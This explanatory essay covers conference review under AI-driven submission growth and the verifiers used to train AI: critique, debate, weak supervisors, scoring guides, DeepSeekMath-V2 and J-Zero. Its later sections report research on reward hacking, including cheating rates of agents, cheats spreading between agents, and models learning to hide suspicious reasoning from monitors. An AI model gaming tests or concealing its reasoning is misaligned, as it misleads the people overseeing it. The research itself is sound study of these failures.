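Experts often disagree about difficult work. In 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. The committees made different decisions on 23% of the papers, compared with the roughly 35% expected if both had accepted the same share at random. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

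AI is now giving such reviewers more to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. The program committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee expects more papers than can be discussed properly, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions.

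Each author may therefore appear on at most five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are open to the public, and reviewers may use language models to help them. Authors must also record a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct and important proof could be rejected this way. The rule makes more sense for a conference than for a journal, since conferences exist partly so that researchers can learn from each other's talks.

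STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. The committee reports about 800 for STOC 2025 and STOC 2026 but doesn't say whether that is per edition. It almost certainly is, because the committee considered 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable forecast for 2027. From 800, that would be growth of 50% to 100%, and the related conferences SODA and ITCS had just grown by 50% and 66%. Submissions to STOC have therefore roughly doubled, despite the limit on authors. The number under review may be somewhat lower, because papers without a video by November 16 count as withdrawn.

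The committee has 99 members, so there are about 17 papers per member. If every paper gets three reviews, that makes about 50 reviews per member in the three months before authors receive decisions, though outside reviewers will do some of them. When time is short, papers may go to whoever is available instead of whoever knows the subject best.

Other fields and publishers face the same pressure to different degrees. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the largest server for research papers not yet reviewed, doubled in two years and that its moderators are struggling to keep up. ArXiv responded by limiting how many papers one person can submit, a decision Jones (2026) examines in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* In economics, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) finds signs of AI writing in 25% to 50% of working papers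 but a smaller change in submissions to journals and conferences.

### Correct, important and wanted

Computers can take over some of this work. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a long proof is valid, as it did in November 2026 for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude. For papers in ordinary mathematical language, Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes a tool that checks an author's reasoning before submission, though it sometimes lacks specialist knowledge.

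A valid proof can still be of no interest to anyone. A theorem's importance depends partly on facts that will emerge later, such as whether it helps to prove other theorems, and partly on what mathematicians want from their field. Some may value a short explanation of an old result more than a new result that nobody understands. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) urges institutions to decide which kinds of mathematical work to encourage now that AI can solve many research problems, and to reward people who do that work.

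In matters of taste, people's opinions are the standard. A system may know far more about baking than its user does, but if the user finds the cake too sweet, the system can't prove them wrong. Its knowledge helps it predict what the user will like.

Deciding whether a purpose is acceptable involves both facts and values. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter that threatens to expose the landlord's private life. An AI system might predict the consequences better than any person could, but a better prediction doesn't settle whether it should help, even if the threat would work, because that is a question about how people may treat each other.

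Training a model on human comparisons makes raters' mistakes hard to tell apart from real disagreements. If raters choose a polite letter over a blunt one 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 gives the polite letter a score 0.41 higher. The score gap is the same whether everyone prefers polite letters but chooses wrongly 40% of the time, or 40% of people prefer blunt ones. A model that maximizes the score will write polite letters for everybody. That is the right outcome if the 40% were mistakes, but if they were preferences, the model should have asked each user which kind of letter they wanted.

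## What can support or replace human judgment?

A reviewer who would never find the mistake in a long program may recognize it once someone points to the right line. Models can point out such mistakes, and in some systems they now do nearly all of the judging. A system with less human involvement depends more on the models' judgment being sound.

### Helping a person decide

A critique model reads a piece of work and lists possible problems, so the reviewer only has to check each one. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to do this for code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them to give the model training examples with known errors. On programs that contained a language model's mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but reviewers who worked with it made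 fewer false reports than it did alone.

Critique works only if a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. Anyone who can program can confirm that a line of code divides by zero. But if the critique is that a proof overlooks a special case, a reviewer who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell whether that case matters.

Debate makes the reviewer's job easier. Two models argue for different answers, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In a 2024 experiment, the debaters had read a story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted before choosing between two answers. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. That same year, Google DeepMind found that debate helped a weaker model acting as judge when the debaters had a text it couldn't see,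 but not consistently on other tasks, such as mathematics.

Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. This fails if a dishonest debater can build an argument so long that the honest one can't find the faulty step, even though it knows the argument is wrong. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, tries to solve this problem. One model splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to locate the exact error. The proposal includes a proof that an honest debater can win, but it assumes idealized debaters and excludes arguments whose conclusion depends on tiny differences in those estimates.

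### Labels from a weaker supervisor

People could also label the training examples as well as they can and hope that a stronger model learns what they meant, mistakes aside. Researchers test this by letting a small model play the part of the people. They train a large model on the small one's labels and measure how much of the gap between the two it closes:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

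The ceiling is the large student model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. With a supervisor that is right 60% of the time and a ceiling of 90%, a student that reaches 84% has recovered 24 of the 30 percentage points between them, or 80% of the gap.

OpenAI ran the best-known version in 2023, with GPT-4 as the student and a model about as capable as GPT-2 as the supervisor. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when the training method favored its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. With ordinary training, it recovered only about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. This is discouraging because reward models have to predict preferences.

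A student can outperform its supervisor if it already has some grasp of the task from pretraining and the supervisor's errors follow no pattern it can learn. Random mistakes largely cancel out, as they do with human raters. But if a supervisor sorting letters as polite or rude marks every sarcastic letter as polite, the student can learn that rule just as easily as the right one. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues reported in 2025 that when the supervisor had to label data unlike its own training data, the stronger student often ended up worse than its supervisor. People who label work beyond their own experience face much the same problem.

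### Written scoring guides

People can also list what a good answer contains and have a model score answers against the list. A guide for the letter to the landlord might give two points for naming the broken heating, two for citing the right law and one for a polite tone. A model can answer these narrow questions more reliably than "How good is this letter?" People can also see where a score came from.

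OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is a large example. For 5,000 conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and a model checks each response against them. The physicians wrote the criteria once, and developers can now use them to score any number of responses. But the guide has to list everything that matters, or a letter could earn all five points and still make the landlord less willing to help.

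A model's overall verdict is less trustworthy without a guide. In their survey of self-improving AI, Chen and colleagues cite early research in which model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time but were swayed by the order and length of the answers and favored their own writing. They also describe a recent test in which twelve leading models rated the soundness of 1,099 research proposals and were too optimistic compared with the scientists who had reviewed the work.

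### A verifier for ordinary proofs

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to turn a scoring guide into a training signal. Its goal was a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Such a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and the proof checker Lean can't read it. Models trained only on final answers were also poor at checking proofs, and often accepted ones with obvious errors.

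DeepSeek's guide has three scores. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A second model, the verifier, then learned to list a proof's flaws and give it a score. Its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

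so a verifier that gave 1 to a proof the expert had scored 0.5 earned half the reward.

The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing a flaw. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained another model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws cited were real and justified the score. The verifier's reward was multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a flaw earned nothing even when the score was right. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier supplied both these ratings and part of the reward, so the ratings may overstate the improvement.

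### Teaching the prover to find its own errors

When the team asked the proof-writing model to check its own work, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. They therefore trained it to write a proof followed by an honest assessment. For a proof that the verifier scores s and the prover itself scores s′, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

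where m is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's self-assessment. If that rating is 1 whenever the prover's score is accurate, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives a higher reward for admitting a fatal error than for hiding it, and the highest reward for repairing it. This gives it an incentive to look for mistakes before it finishes.

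As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and the verifier needed new training examples. At first, mathematicians labeled these, starting from a list of suspected flaws that the verifier produced by reviewing each proof several times. Shao and colleagues then automated the labeling. The verifier reviews a proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every reported flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of them, the proof gets the lowest score from the reviews. If it confirms none, the proof gets a 1. The team discards the remaining cases or sends them to an expert.

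Both steps are needed. Suppose a single review has a 10% chance of detecting a subtle flaw and a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent one in a correct proof. With 64 independent reviews, the chance of detecting the real flaw rises to 99.9%, but the chance of at least one false alarm on a correct proof rises to 96%. The meta-verifier is meant to remove the false alarms, and judging a specific complaint is easier than searching a whole proof.

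In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. The team says the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments but gives no figure.

For the hardest contest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs, reviewed each one 64 times and used the criticisms to write up to 512 new proofs per round, for as many as 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The proofs it got fully right had passed all 64 reviews. When it failed, it could usually identify what was wrong.

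The calculation with 64 reviews assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the flaw. In the final system, one model both wrote and reviewed the proofs. If the model wrongly treats a theorem as applying to all functions, it may use the theorem in a proof and then approve that step in all 64 reviews. The experts' grades suggest that this was rare on contest problems, which draw on well-known mathematics. Such mistakes would be harder to detect in a new area of research, where few people could grade the result.

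### A judge that learns with the solver

Models that review their own work without outside information tend to add less and less that is new. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single check against outside information in the third round led them to add new information again.

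*J-Zero* tries to keep such a loop going on tasks that have no right answer, such as writing a resignation email. A challenger model writes requests, a solver model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The solver is rewarded for high scores and the challenger for low ones. The judge is trained too, because the solver would eventually learn everything a fixed judge can distinguish, much as a model trained on a verifier's decisions converges to the verifier's beliefs.

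*J-Zero* trains its judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, since only the solver has been trained to answer. In others, the models split a task into parts, solve each part and combine the results, and the combined answer counts as better than the solver's direct answer. Training the judge on its own scores would only reinforce its existing judgments.

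The researchers checked these assumptions by asking a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger labels at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It agreed with only 21.1% of the labels for the combined answers in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. From the fourth round on, it agreed with more than half of them, and eventually with 70% to 80%.

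The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Judge never changes | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trains too | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Scores were still rising after ten rounds with a trained judge but leveled off after about three with a fixed one. But the fixed judge alone accounts for 82% of the improvement on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. A different starting model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, gained only 0.35 points on open-ended tasks.

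The "zero" in the name again leaves out earlier human input, since the judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built from preference data that people and models had curated together. Ten rounds added only about 5,000 pairs to that training. The judge's accuracy on an independent test of reward models rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, so the added training hadn't pulled it away from outside standards. The researchers also used outside benchmarks to decide when to stop. But nothing inside the loop ties the judge to what people want. If the solver found a style that the judge scored highly and people disliked, the pairs would correct this only by accident. Other models graded the open-ended tasks, so the results don't show directly that people would prefer the answers.

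### Passing the check and doing the job

A check can be free of errors and still test the wrong thing. The proof checker Lean will accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. Suppose someone wants a theorem about odd primes greater than 2 but types "even" by mistake. There are no even primes greater than 2, so any claim about them can be proved, including that they all equal 7. Lean will accept the proof, but it doesn't establish anything about odd primes.

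Software tests can also miss things that developers care about. If the tests check only the order of the names, a program that sorts a customer list correctly in every test may still take an hour on a long list, or save customers' passwords where anyone can read them.

An answer key also leaves out the reasoning. Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning was sufficient for a reader to reach the answer. To test sufficiency, they removed the answer and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, with and without the original question. After reinforcement learning on final answers, the reasoning became less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks. When they also rewarded the model for using its reasoning and making it sufficient, both measures improved and accuracy stayed the same.

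Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A model can do this without intending to deceive, because training makes any behavior that scores well more likely, including unintended shortcuts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) explains that successful cheating during training therefore strengthens the tendency to cheat. Closing loopholes helps, but more capable models can find more of them.

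People or other models can look for signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes down. But this check can stop working if developers make it part of the reward. According to Rogero, a model penalized for suspicious reasoning may learn to hide it and continue cheating.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, so rates can differ widely within one company.

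Small differences in this ranking mean little. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Cheating rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found rates from 0% to only 13.9%.

These figures show how finished agents behaved in particular tests. They don't show what in the agents' training caused that behavior, because the companies' models differ in data, rewards, instructions and much else. Greater ability doesn't explain the differences either. Two of the studies Rogero reviews found that more capable models generally cheat more, though in each study one company's models were an exception. Another study found the opposite.

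When AI agents work together, rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had correctly rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A system that shares work between agents may therefore need to remove rejected cheats, not just label them.

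A learned judge can also detect cheating that an exact check misses. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model reading AI agents' solutions to programming problems was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and that extra tests hidden from the agents added little.

### Comparing the verifiers

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable source of feedback, followed by software tests, learned judges and a model's confidence in its own answers. Each source in this ranking can cover a wider range of tasks than the one before it. They call this a pattern in the research, not a measured law. The table adds the methods that keep a person involved.

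| Verifier | Cost of one check | What it can cover | Independence from the learner | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Low once the proof is in formal language | Formal statements | High | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Software tests | Low to run, higher to write | The behavior that the tests try | High if the learner can't see or change them | Passes a program that fails elsewhere |
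| Learned proof verifier | Moderate, because it needs many reviews | Proofs in ordinary language | Low if one model writes and reviews | Misses a mistake it would make itself |
| Model with a scoring guide | Low to run, but experts write the guide | Most written work | Moderate, since people choose the criteria | Ignores whatever the guide leaves out |
| Person helped by critique or debate | High | Work the person can follow with help | High, unless the models mislead the person | Accepts a convincing false argument |
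| Model's own confidence | Almost none | Anything | None | Rewards confident mistakes |

Independence from the learner is easy to overlook because a verifier's accuracy doesn't measure it. Two judges may each be right 90% of the time on ordinary work, but if one makes the same mistakes as the learner, training with it will reinforce them. The other, whose mistakes are independent of the learner's, would catch most of them.

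Developers can combine a narrow, reliable verifier with a broader but weaker one that covers what the first cannot check. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) rank a model's attempts by an exact check of the answer, then use a learned judge of the reasoning to order attempts with the same result. A wrong answer can therefore never outrank a correct one, however highly the judge rates its reasoning. On four sets of medical questions, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% with this method and 62.7% with the exact check alone. When assessing whether clinical trials were biased, it averaged 59.5% with both, 57.7% with the check alone and 54.7% with the judge alone.

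The ranking also provides a training signal when every attempt at a problem is correct, whereas GRPO would provide none. But the same formula applies when every attempt is wrong, so the wrong answer with the most convincing reasoning gets the highest advantage, and training makes that answer more likely.
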